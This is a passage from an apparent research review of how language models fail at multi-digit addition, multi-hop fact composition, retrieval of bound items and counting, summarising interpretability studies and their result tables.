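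The range of numbers the mechanism can handle matters more for explaining failure than whether it counts as an algorithm. Rotation is exact in principle, but only over the range that the circles and the line cover. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break in GPT-J's number representations at 100, and they think the model represents three-digit numbers in a separate space. Neither account describes a method that works for numbers of any size or predicts how accuracy should fall as numbers get longer.

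### One digit of lookahead

Models write an answer from left to right, so to write the first digit of a long sum, a model has to know whether a carry will arrive from the columns to its right, which it hasn't written yet. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one column ahead.

Their example is 147 + 255 = 402. The hundreds digits sum to 3, so the answer starts with 3 or 4 depending on the carry from the tens. The tens digits sum to 9, which produces a carry only if the ones digits also produce one, as they do here (7 + 5 = 12). A model that uses only the tens digits to predict the carry can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. In 147 + 293, by contrast, the tens digits sum to 13, so there is a carry whatever the last digits are.

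If this account is right, adding more numbers at once should make the problem worse. With k numbers, where k is at most 10, a column can receive a carry of anything from 0 to k − 1. Whether this changes what the column passes on depends on the last digit of its own total. With four numbers, the incoming carry is at most 3, so it can make a difference only if the total ends in 7, 8 or 9. In general, k − 1 of the ten possible last digits are ambiguous. For random numbers, all ten are equally likely, which gives a simple formula:

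share of ambiguous cases = (k − 1)/10

The share is 10% for two numbers and 30% for four. For k numbers, a model that guesses between two options in these cases and makes no other errors would get the first digit right with probability 1 − (k − 1)/20.

Baeumel and colleagues predict slightly higher accuracies because they treat every column total as equally likely. With two numbers, they count one ambiguous total, 9, out of 19 possible totals. But 9 comes up more often than 1 time in 19, because ten pairs of digits sum to 9, while only one pair sums to 18. The table compares both predictions with the accuracy of two models on the first digit of the answer. The models added three-digit numbers, and the prompt included one solved example.

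| Numbers added | Ambiguous cases | Prediction by Baeumel and colleagues | Prediction for random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 97.4% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 92.8% | 90% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 87.8% | 85% | 81.4% | 90.7% |

The nearly perfect match for two numbers is partly luck, because the original prediction makes two errors that offset each other. It includes too few ambiguous cases, but it also assumes that models do no better than chance on them. In a separate test with 100 sums of each kind, Mistral got the first digit right in 71% to 77% of the ambiguous cases and Gemma in 81% to 86%. The models therefore seem to have some information from beyond the neighbouring column, but not enough to be reliable. If a tenth of all cases are ambiguous and a model gets 80% of those and all of the rest right, its overall accuracy is 98%.

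The same test supports the account's core prediction about which sums will fail, because both models got at least 99% of the first digits right whenever the neighbouring column settled the carry. The probe results are also consistent with the account. While the models were writing the hundreds digit, a probe could identify the last digit of the answer with less than 24% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and it identified the tens digit notably better. But Baeumel and colleagues didn't patch or remove anything inside the models, so they haven't shown which components look ahead or that the models depend on them.

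Llama 3 8B writes three digits in one token, so it has to work out all the carries within a token in a single forward pass. It made no mistakes on the ambiguous three-digit sums. Its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply in six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where a carry starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds column, which sums to 9, into the first token. Larger tokens therefore let the model handle a chain of carries within a token, but not one that crossed from the second token into the first.

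For longer numbers, the lookahead account leads to a prediction that Baeumel and colleagues didn't test. Two numbers with n digits have n − 1 columns in which a sum of 9 can leave the next digit undecided. If each column has a 10% chance of being ambiguous and the model guesses correctly half the time, the chance of a fully correct answer is about 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, which is 63% for ten digits and 38% for twenty. If the model is right on 80% of the ambiguous columns, those chances rise to 83% and 68%. The curve has the same shape as for random slips, but here the error rate follows from the strategy, and errors should occur only next to columns that sum to 9.

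A short lookahead can't be the only reason models fail when they add several numbers. The last digit of an answer doesn't depend on a carry, yet with four numbers, Mistral got it right only 66% of the time and Gemma 73%. Mistral got the whole answer right 44% of the time and Gemma 55%. The models must therefore also have trouble adding up a single column. Baeumel and colleagues didn't test larger models, which may look further ahead.

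### A newer model that writes one digit at a time

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They recorded its internal state as it wrote each digit. In the final layer, the states form ten clusters, one for each digit. Within a cluster, the states are sorted by the carry their column received (0, 1 or 2). The states behind wrong answers mostly lie in the sparse areas between clusters. Probes could read both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit from the same state, even when the two differed.

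Wen and colleagues explain these errors with the noisy carry estimate that Bolton and colleagues tried to apply to multiplication. In 147 + 255, the last two digits of each number add up to 47 + 55 = 102, so the value to be rounded down for the hundreds digit is 1.02. A little noise could push this value below 1 and turn the 4 into a 3. The noise is random, with standard deviation σ.

This resembles a one-digit lookahead, since the neighbouring column contributes most to the estimate and each further column counts a tenth as much as the one before it. But the two accounts make different predictions for particular sums. The table shows how often the carry would be wrong under each account, taking σ = 0.05 for illustration.

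| Sum | True value before rounding down | One-digit lookahead | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 150 + 240 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 + 250 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

The noisy estimate can explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than chance on ambiguous sums. With σ = 0.05, a model would get about 73% of them right, close to Mistral's result. This is a weak test, because one can always choose σ to match a single number. Sums such as 150 + 250 would be a better test, since a model that looks one column ahead should easily get them right.

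The evidence from Qwen3-4B also has gaps. The map of the final layer shows where the wrong answers lie, but not what put them there. Wen and colleagues also infer the carry that the model used by assuming that it adds the digits within each column correctly. They checked this assumption for Qwen3-4B, but it would be a poor one for Mistral and Gemma, which often got even the last digit wrong when adding four numbers.

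## Facts combined in two or more steps

Answering a question about facts can require finding another fact first, much as a digit in long addition can depend on a carry from another column. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model must first identify the performer, John Lennon, and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the intermediate answer, here John Lennon, the bridge entity. These questions are useful for studying errors because researchers can also ask about each fact separately to check whether the model can recall it.

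### Knowing both facts but not the combination

The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong when it knows both facts needed to answer them. If a model knows both facts for 80 questions but answers only 44 of them correctly, its gap is 45%. Press and colleagues documented the gap in GPT-3 models in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it in newer models on four tasks with 100 examples each. In one task, the model gets a book's title and has to give the author's birth year. In another, it has to add 100 to a number and double the result.

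| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini (reasoning) | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the gap did not shrink from Llama 3 70B to the instruction-tuned 405B model. The reasoning models were allowed up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so they could write down the bridge entity first.

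Some of the gap comes from the prompts, which showed ten solved examples without stating the task. A model had to infer that the year after each book title was the author's year of birth. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as model size increased, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

Random errors don't explain the rest well. The models always picked their most probable token, so a model that repeated its two successful lookups in sequence would answer the combined question correctly.

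*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small models on 20 pairs of facts. The models knew nearly every fact but combined only 11 or 12 of the pairs correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that they completed only the first step.

Newer models do better, even without a chain of thought. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post, tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. If models combined each additional fact as reliably as they did in the two-hop questions, the three-hop scores would be 36% for Gemini and 10% for Claude, which is close to the actual results.

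Models seem to need a lot of training to learn to combine facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Even models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat random guessing when asked directly for the birth year of one of these other people.

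### Finding the bridge too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced two-hop questions through six models from the Llama and Pythia families. They started with 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer from part of the wording, such as "The spouse of *Imagine* is". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

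The study used a method called Patchscopes to read the internal states. It takes the state at one token and layer and inserts it into a separate prompt in which the model describes a series of names. If the model then describes John Lennon, the state contained information about him. Patchscopes can detect such information at early layers where the logit lens does not.

When models answered correctly, the process usually had three stages:

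1. In the lower layers, the bridge entity became readable at the last token of the first hop, "Imagine". In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, this happened at about layer 8 on average.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carried information from there to the last token of the question, "is".
3. In the middle and upper layers, the final answer became readable at the last token. In Llama 2 13B, this happened at about layer 17.

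This order could explain failures because each layer has its own weights, so a fact available in layer 10 may not be available in layer 20. Suppose a 32-layer model looks up marriages in layers 8 to 16. The model can still find Ono if the information identifying Lennon reaches the last token at layer 12, but not if it arrives at layer 18, because the layers that look up marriages have already run.

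Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved a token's state from a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer. The layers in between then processed it a second time. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable and how often back-patching corrected a wrong answer.

| Model | Bridge found, correct answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | Fixed by patching at end of first hop | Fixed by patching at last token |
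|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The success rates are upper limits, because an error counted as fixed if any combination of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations. If each had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, independently of the others, luck alone would fix 39% of the errors. The combinations aren't actually independent, and the successes clustered in particular layers, so luck is unlikely to explain them all. But the test doesn't provide a way to correct a model without already knowing the right answer.

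The timing results are also weaker than the title suggests. The bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers in only four of the six models, and in Llama 2 7B the difference was 0.2 layers. In Pythia 6.9B it appeared earlier in wrong answers, yet this model had the highest repair rate. The back-patching results therefore support the idea that later layers sometimes can't complete the second lookup, but they don't support the idea that a delay in the first lookup is the usual reason.

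Patchscopes also recovered the correct final answer for between 33% and 65% of the wrong responses. These could be readout failures, but inserting a state into a second prompt lets the model process it further, so the method may complete a lookup that the original run left unfinished.

### Why a fact can work in one position and fail in another

Small models trained from scratch give clearer evidence about where facts are available. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. The model saw every fact on its own during training, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of them.

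After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training questions but got at most 9% of new combinations of the same facts right. With about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on these approached 100%. The modular addition model showed the same late improvement, which researchers call grokking. On questions that combined two of the remaining 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

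Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to find the circuit. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity at layer 5. The upper layers combine the bridge entity with the second relation to look up the second fact. The model therefore needs two copies of many facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper. Training does not reward storing a fact in the upper layers if that fact never serves as a second hop.

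The same circuit explains why the model stopped memorising. In one setting, memorising would have meant storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers to two-hop questions, a total of 313,600 items. The circuit requires storing each fact at most twice, which takes no more than 80,000 items. As in modular addition, the penalty on large weights favoured the more compact solution. The ratio of two-hop questions to facts determined how quickly the model improved, while the overall amount of data made little difference.

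If this account is right, the model should be able to use a fact that has not appeared in two-hop questions before when it is the first hop, but not when it is the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the two cases separately. The table also includes a looped model, which runs the same layers twice and so can use the same stored facts for both hops.

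| Facts never used in two-hop training questions | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% |
| Only the first | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Only the second | Near chance | 97% |
| Both | Near chance | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues refine the explanation. When the standard model answers a single-hop question, its lower layers have already found the answer, so its upper layers only learn to pass it on. They tested this by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal states. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although the extra training included no two-hop questions. This evidence is unusually strong because the mechanism predicts which questions fail, and changing it removes many of the failures.

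Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer to compare two entities, for example by age. It looked up both values at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact, and it succeeded on facts it had never seen in a comparison. This task requires two lookups, as the two-hop task does, so the number of facts is not the obstacle. In the two-hop task, however, one lookup depends on the other.

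Evidence from larger models is partly consistent with this account. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned through extra training, but could combine an invented fact with a natural one. This result fits the account if the natural fact comes second and the model's earlier training text already used it as a second step. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) finds that models usually can't give the birthday of a held-out person's friend, even when they can separately name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

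### Two kinds of failure in larger models

A missing second copy can't explain every error. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the questions that Biran and colleagues collected. They divided the errors by whether the model could answer a different question with the same bridge entity and second hop. For example, a model might fail to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country but name it correctly when the question refers to Russia through another person. In that case, the model can use the fact that Moscow is Russia's capital in the second hop.

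They first checked that the models use the bridge entity. If they do, replacing the representation of France at the last token with one of China should change the currency in the answer to the renminbi. Such replacements had the expected effect in 85% of cases in Llama 3 and 97% in Qwen. The table shows how often Patchscopes could read the relevant information in Llama 3.

| Result | Bridge at end of first hop | Bridge at last token | First layer with bridge at last token | Answer at last token |
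|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63% | 68% | 13.2 | 57% |
| Wrong, but right by another route | 75% | 60% | 9.8 | 23% |
| Wrong by every route | 49% | 18% | 21.1 | 18% |

When the model failed by every route, the bridge entity rarely reached the last token, and when it did, it arrived late. "Hopping too late" fits these failures best, although it describes only the few in which the entity arrived at all. When the model succeeded by another route, the bridge entity generally did reach the last token, even earlier than in correct answers, but the second lookup still failed.

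Yao and colleagues suggest that the bridge signal is too weak in the second situation. Back-patching, which gives the model another chance to strengthen the signal, worked better on these errors. Copying the bridge directly to the last token usually worked better on questions that failed by every route. This difference supports the idea of two separate faults, but the researchers inferred the signal's weakness from the repairs rather than measuring it. Two questions with the same number of steps can therefore fail for different reasons, even when the model has learned all the facts.

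### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model resolves one hop at a time, each bridge entity should appear before the answers that depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, Patchscopes decoded the final answer at the last token by layer 4.2 on average, but did not decode the first bridge entity at an earlier token until layer 5.6.

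Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many entities that fit the context, including possible final answers, and later attention layers select among them. For example, if a question ends by asking for a country's official language, "English" could be readable in the model's internal states before the model has identified the country. To test whether this early recall matters, they disrupted the internal states at different tokens. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens affected the answer more than disrupting the subject token, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3, disrupting the subject token had the larger effect. GPT-J, the weaker model, may therefore rely more on what the question's wording makes likely.

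This does not overturn the two-hop findings. The researchers saw no inversion on two-hop questions, and the averages include only cases where Patchscopes could read the entity. They selected questions by whether the model answered the whole question and each part correctly, while Biran and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording. Some of the early answers could be lucky guesses.

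Their counts of right and wrong answers can also be used to test the idea. The table includes only questions for which the model knew every fact. The predictions assume that the model is as likely to combine each additional fact successfully as it is to combine the two facts in a two-hop question.

| Hops | Llama 3 8B | Prediction | GPT-J | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | – | 44% | – |
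| 3 | 41% | 35% | 27% | 19% |
| 4 | 41% | 21% | 19% | 8% |

Accuracy fell much less than it would if errors accumulated at a constant rate. Shortcuts could explain this, since a guess based on the last part of a question doesn't become harder when the chain gets longer. The longer questions may also have involved easier relations. Accuracy did fall at about the predicted rate on the LessWrong questions, which leave less room for such guesses because the intermediate answer is often a number.

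### Direct and step-by-step answers

A model may also skip the intermediate answer, called the bridge entity, in two-hop tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B and recorded how high the bridge entity ranked among all tokens. Their score is 1 if it ranks first at some layer, 1/2 if its best rank is second, and so on.

When the task was to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym usually appeared inside the model before the Spanish word did. This mechanism is called compositional. The other mechanism, called direct, was typical when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, where there was usually no sign of the director. Most examples were clearly one or the other, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

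The mechanism the model used was only weakly related to how often it was right. Across tasks, the intermediate answer's score explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). In four other models, the figure ranged from 8% to 45%. When Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at each task separately, they found that the intermediate answer was often clearly present in wrong responses too. It appeared clearer in correct responses when all tasks were combined, but they attribute that difference mainly to an uneven mix of tasks.

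The geometry of the model's word vectors did predict the mechanism. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the input's vector brings it close to the vector of the correct answer. The better this worked for a task, the more the model tended to answer directly. This relationship explained 65% of the variation in Llama 3 3B and between 61% and 75% in the other models. A model can thus do a two-step task in a single step if training has arranged the vectors of the inputs and answers suitably.

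These results count against a simple rule that step-by-step computation is reliable and direct computation is not. They don't show that the mechanism is irrelevant to errors, for three reasons:

- **Few tasks.** The analysis covers twelve tasks. By a standard calculation, the true r² for accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.7, and for geometry from about 0.2 to 0.9. The other models' results add limited support because they come from largely the same tasks.
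- **Invisible steps.** The logit lens may have missed some intermediate answers. When the researchers used a version of Patchscopes instead, geometry explained only 30% of the variation.
- **No test on new combinations.** A direct mechanism could work well on familiar pairs and fail on unfamiliar ones. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect step-by-step computation to generalise better but did not test this, and none of their tasks has more than two steps.

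Patching confirmed that some of the visible steps affect the answer. In the translation tasks, inserting the state for another word's antonym almost eliminated the original answer. The effects were generally smaller in examples that showed no intermediate answer.

The prompts may also have encouraged direct answers, because they didn't name the two relations. Biran and colleagues used questions that spelled out both hops, and with Patchscopes they could read the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of cases. How a question is phrased could therefore affect which mechanism a model uses, even when the facts are the same.

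### Do harder questions use more layers?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B and found no sign that longer chains of dependent steps involve later layers. Longer chains should do so if models resolve the steps in successive layers. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it and almost none on later tokens. The second half seemed mostly to refine the prediction of the next token.

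To compare questions of different difficulty, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later tokens:

depth score = sum over layers of (layer number × effect) / sum of all effects

If layers 10 and 30 mattered equally and no other layers mattered, the score would be 20. The score didn't rise with the number of hops in factual questions or the difficulty of mathematics problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same result for three benchmarks that range from everyday language to competition mathematics.

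Curth and colleagues found some signs of the opposite with a more controlled task. Their stories consist of statements such as "Michael has a son called John" and "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's".

| | Csordás and colleagues | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty | Number of hops, or a benchmark's difficulty rating | Number of family relations to combine, from 2 to 10 |
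| Examples per level | 20 | 100, or up to 30 for patching |
| Answers | Often several tokens, with effects averaged | Always one token |
| Measure of depth | Effect of each layer on later tokens | Layer at which the answer becomes readable, and layers through which information about a relation moves |

In several of the larger pretrained models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers could be read several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. In patching experiments, models generally began to move information between tokens earlier when the story was longer, which left more layers for combining it.

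Much of the disagreement may come from the measures used. The depth score counts effects on later tokens, but Biran and colleagues found the second hop at the last token of the question, where it directly affects the next token. The score could therefore fail to count it. Averaging over an answer of several tokens could also hide a difference that affects only the first token. However, the pretrained models in Curth's study often failed on long stories, and a late or missing answer doesn't show that a model used the extra layers to work through the chain.

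Both groups found clearer signs of adaptive depth in models trained specifically for a task. Csordás and colleagues saw small models trained from scratch on mathematics use later layers for later steps, although they examined only four examples. Curth and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Pythia models extra training on 1,000 family stories. When they trained all the weights, answers to longer stories became readable later in the network. When they trained only the attention heads, this pattern disappeared, though the models still used more layers to move information between tokens for longer stories.

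Using more layers for harder stories did not make the models better at stories beyond the training range. The models with only their attention heads adjusted stayed accurate on stories with 11 to 15 relations, while the fully retrained models got worse. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully retrained models had learned to use all their layers on the training stories and had no more to use on longer ones. But full retraining also destroyed the models' general language ability, so the drop in accuracy could have another cause.

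## Keeping track of many items: retrieval and counting

A model can fail at a task that requires only one lookup, even with every fact it needs in the prompt, because the prompt contains too many similar items. It can also fail for this reason when it only has to count the items.

### Three ways to find a paired item

To answer the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", a model must have linked Tim to tea, which researchers call binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied binding in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and found three mechanisms. The positional mechanism, which earlier work had suggested models use, retrieves the food from the fourth pair because Tim is in the fourth pair. The lexical mechanism retrieves the food that goes with the name Tim. The reflexive mechanism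 follows a pointer that leads straight to the word "tea".

Some questions require the pointer because a token can't attend to later tokens. For "Who loves tea?", "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list, so the model can't store what Tim loves at the "Tim" token, but it can store a pointer back to "Tim" at the "tea" token there. The "tea" in the question then picks up this pointer, and the last token of the prompt uses it to find "Tim".

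On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers used a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the model's internal state at the last token of this prompt, just before the model retrieved the answer, to the last token of the first prompt. The model's answer to the first prompt then depends on which information it uses.

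| Information in the inserted state | Mechanism | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Second pair | Positional | jam |
| Pair that contains Ann | Lexical | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | Reflexive | pie |
| None that the model uses | – | tea |

The inserted state might already have contained the finished answer, which would also explain the answer "pie". To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the first. The patched model did not answer "cod", so the state must have held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the first prompt. When they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it answered "cod".

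### Positions blur as the list grows

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from nearby groups, so a patch that pointed to the tenth group might produce the item from the ninth or the twelfth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with every list length from 3 to 20 groups, and the mechanism became steadily less reliable in the middle as the lists grew longer. A probe also distinguished the middle positions less accurately in longer lists. The earlier studies that explained binding well by position alone had used only two or three groups.

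The lexical and reflexive mechanisms stay sharp, in that each favours exactly one item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score of i = w₁ × bell curve at i, centred on p + w₂ (only if i = l) + w₃ (only if i = r)

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The bell curve's width depends on p and is greatest when p is near the middle of the list. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma 2 2B's responses and tested the formula on held-out combinations of p, l and r. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own. A purely positional account scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

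The 95% agreement was measured on patched runs, in which the researchers had made the three mechanisms disagree, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of a model's errors. When they made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the right item. A blurred position should therefore cause errors mainly when the sharper mechanisms are weak too.

Long texts may create that situation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups and found that the lexical mechanism weakened as the filler grew. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this could explain why models tend to miss information in the middle of long texts, a problem known as "lost in the middle".

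### Do the mechanisms predict retrieval errors?

Retrieval is a strong example of a strategy that works for a few items but becomes less reliable as their number grows, because patching shows that models use the positional mechanism. It is harder to predict which wrong answer a model will give. If the errors occur because the model represents positions imprecisely, it should often answer with an item next to the right one.

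Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested this on seven models. Each prompt contained a list of pairs, 256 tokens of filler and a question about one pair. The pair's position in the list helped to predict whether the model would answer wrongly, with a score between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the models answered wrongly, they chose neighbours of the right item no more often than chance. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that they tested position alone, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined it with the other two mechanisms.

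They also measured how many pairs a model can hold. Among 11 models with up to three billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew roughly as model size to the power 0.82, so doubling the size would multiply that number by about 1.8. Factors other than size also matter. On a coarser test, the Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters held between 3 and 6 pairs, while Qwen2.5 3B reached the test's maximum of 24. The median was 3 pairs for older models and 16 for newer ones.

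The evidence would be stronger if changing the mechanism also changed the errors. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, compared models that encode word order in different ways. Many older models encode each token's position the same way in every layer. Many newer ones vary this by layer, for example by encoding position in layers that see a short stretch of text but not in layers that see the whole prompt. All 13 models with uniform encoding relied most on the positional mechanism, and all 9 with varied encoding relied most on one of the other two mechanisms.

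A controlled comparison used three small models of the same size, trained in the same way. The table shows the versions trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| | Position encoded in every layer | Same, but half the layers see only 128 tokens | Same short view, with no position encoding in the other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of positional to other mechanisms | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Picks the right one of four keys with no shared words | 97% | 83% | 76% |
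| Same, when the keys share two of their four words | 83% | 57% | 47% |
| Returns several values stored under one key | 25% | 26% | 54% |

Enouen and Galhotra conclude that relying less on position makes a model better at gathering related content and worse at telling similar keys apart. The last row fits this well, because accuracy rose only in the model whose mechanisms had shifted. The rows on similar keys fit less well, because the model in the middle column used nearly the same mix of mechanisms as the first one, yet it accounts for 25 of the 36 points lost when keys shared two words, and for 9 of 27 points in the versions trained on shorter texts. Much of the loss must therefore come from something other than the shift in mechanisms, probably the layers' shorter view.

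The findings may also not apply to the newest models. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models can store the traits of both the current entity and the previous one at a single token, but the models it examined made only limited use of the information about the previous one. Newer frontier models could do a task that requires more than this limited use, which suggests that they bind information in a more sophisticated way.

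Recall scores alone can't show whether a model has lost an item or just failed to find it. Ravulapalli and Chadha demonstrate this with a simple formula:

recall = b + (1 − b) × s × a

Here b is the chance of guessing right, s is the chance that the model still holds the item, and a is the chance that it finds an item it holds. If b is 4% and recall is 52%, s × a must be one half. The model could have lost half of the items, or it could hold all of them and find only half. The same ambiguity arises in research on counting, where several groups have looked inside models to resolve it.

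### How far models can count

A model can answer a retrieval question while ignoring most of the list, but to count the items it has to include every one. For *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan asked 205 models how many items there were in strings of identical ones, such as "a,a,a,a". They tested increasing lengths and marked a reply right only if the count was exact. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length that best separates its mostly exact answers from its mostly wrong ones. Most models made isolated errors before reaching that length, so capacity differs from the length of the first error.

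The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the test could have gone up to 3,000. Claude Fable 5 was exact up to 317 items, apart from a few errors. Between the oldest and newest groups of models, the median grew only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text a typical model can take in grew about 80-fold.

Accuracy fell abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a range only a tenth as long as the capacity. This drop can be compared with the two accounts of accumulating errors from the start of the report. Both rows of predictions are for a model with 50% accuracy at 50 items.

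| Account | Where accuracy falls from 80% to 20% |
|---|---|
| Same chance of error for every item | From 16 to 116 items |
| Accumulating noise with a threshold (q = 2) | From 33 to 88 items |
| Measured by Dai and Fan | Within about 5 items |

Accuracy would not drop so sharply either if the model's count only gradually became less precise. If a model rounded a noisy estimate to the nearest whole number, the noise would have to grow fivefold to reduce accuracy from 80% to 20%. That much growth within five items would be sudden, so how the model produces an answer probably changes near the boundary.

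The wrong answers beyond the boundary support this. Dai and Fan found that some were off by a fixed amount, usually a few items but sometimes exactly 50 or 100. Others were round numbers that had little to do with the true count, which suggests guessing. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors. The same error was common when it had to write the answer in words or as separate digits, so the error didn't come from writing the final number. The last digit stayed correct throughout, so the model had kept that part of the count. However, this model reasons before it answers and may have dropped the hundred in its reasoning text.

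Capacity also depends on how the items are formatted. One frontier model counted up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only up to 19 when the separator was a section sign (§). Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models explained 77% of the variation and the format explained 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, differences between models explained 39% and the format explained 30%.

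Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, even though the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some models gained or lost a lot. Dai and Fan attribute the lack of typical improvement to the items being identical. A model can write "37 so far", but nothing in the string marks the 37th item, so the note doesn't help it find its place again.

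Written steps help much more when the items differ and the model can list each one by name. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid distinct records about cities in a longer text and asked models how many there were. In a text of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Averaged over all the sizes tested, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

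### A running count inside the model

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models count one to nine items by keeping a running count as they read or by adding up all the items at once when they reach the question. They copied a model's internal state at one item into a short prompt that had a placeholder item and a question about that item's number. In Qwen2.5 7B, the state of the third "apple" in a list made the model answer 3, and the state of the fifth made it answer 5.

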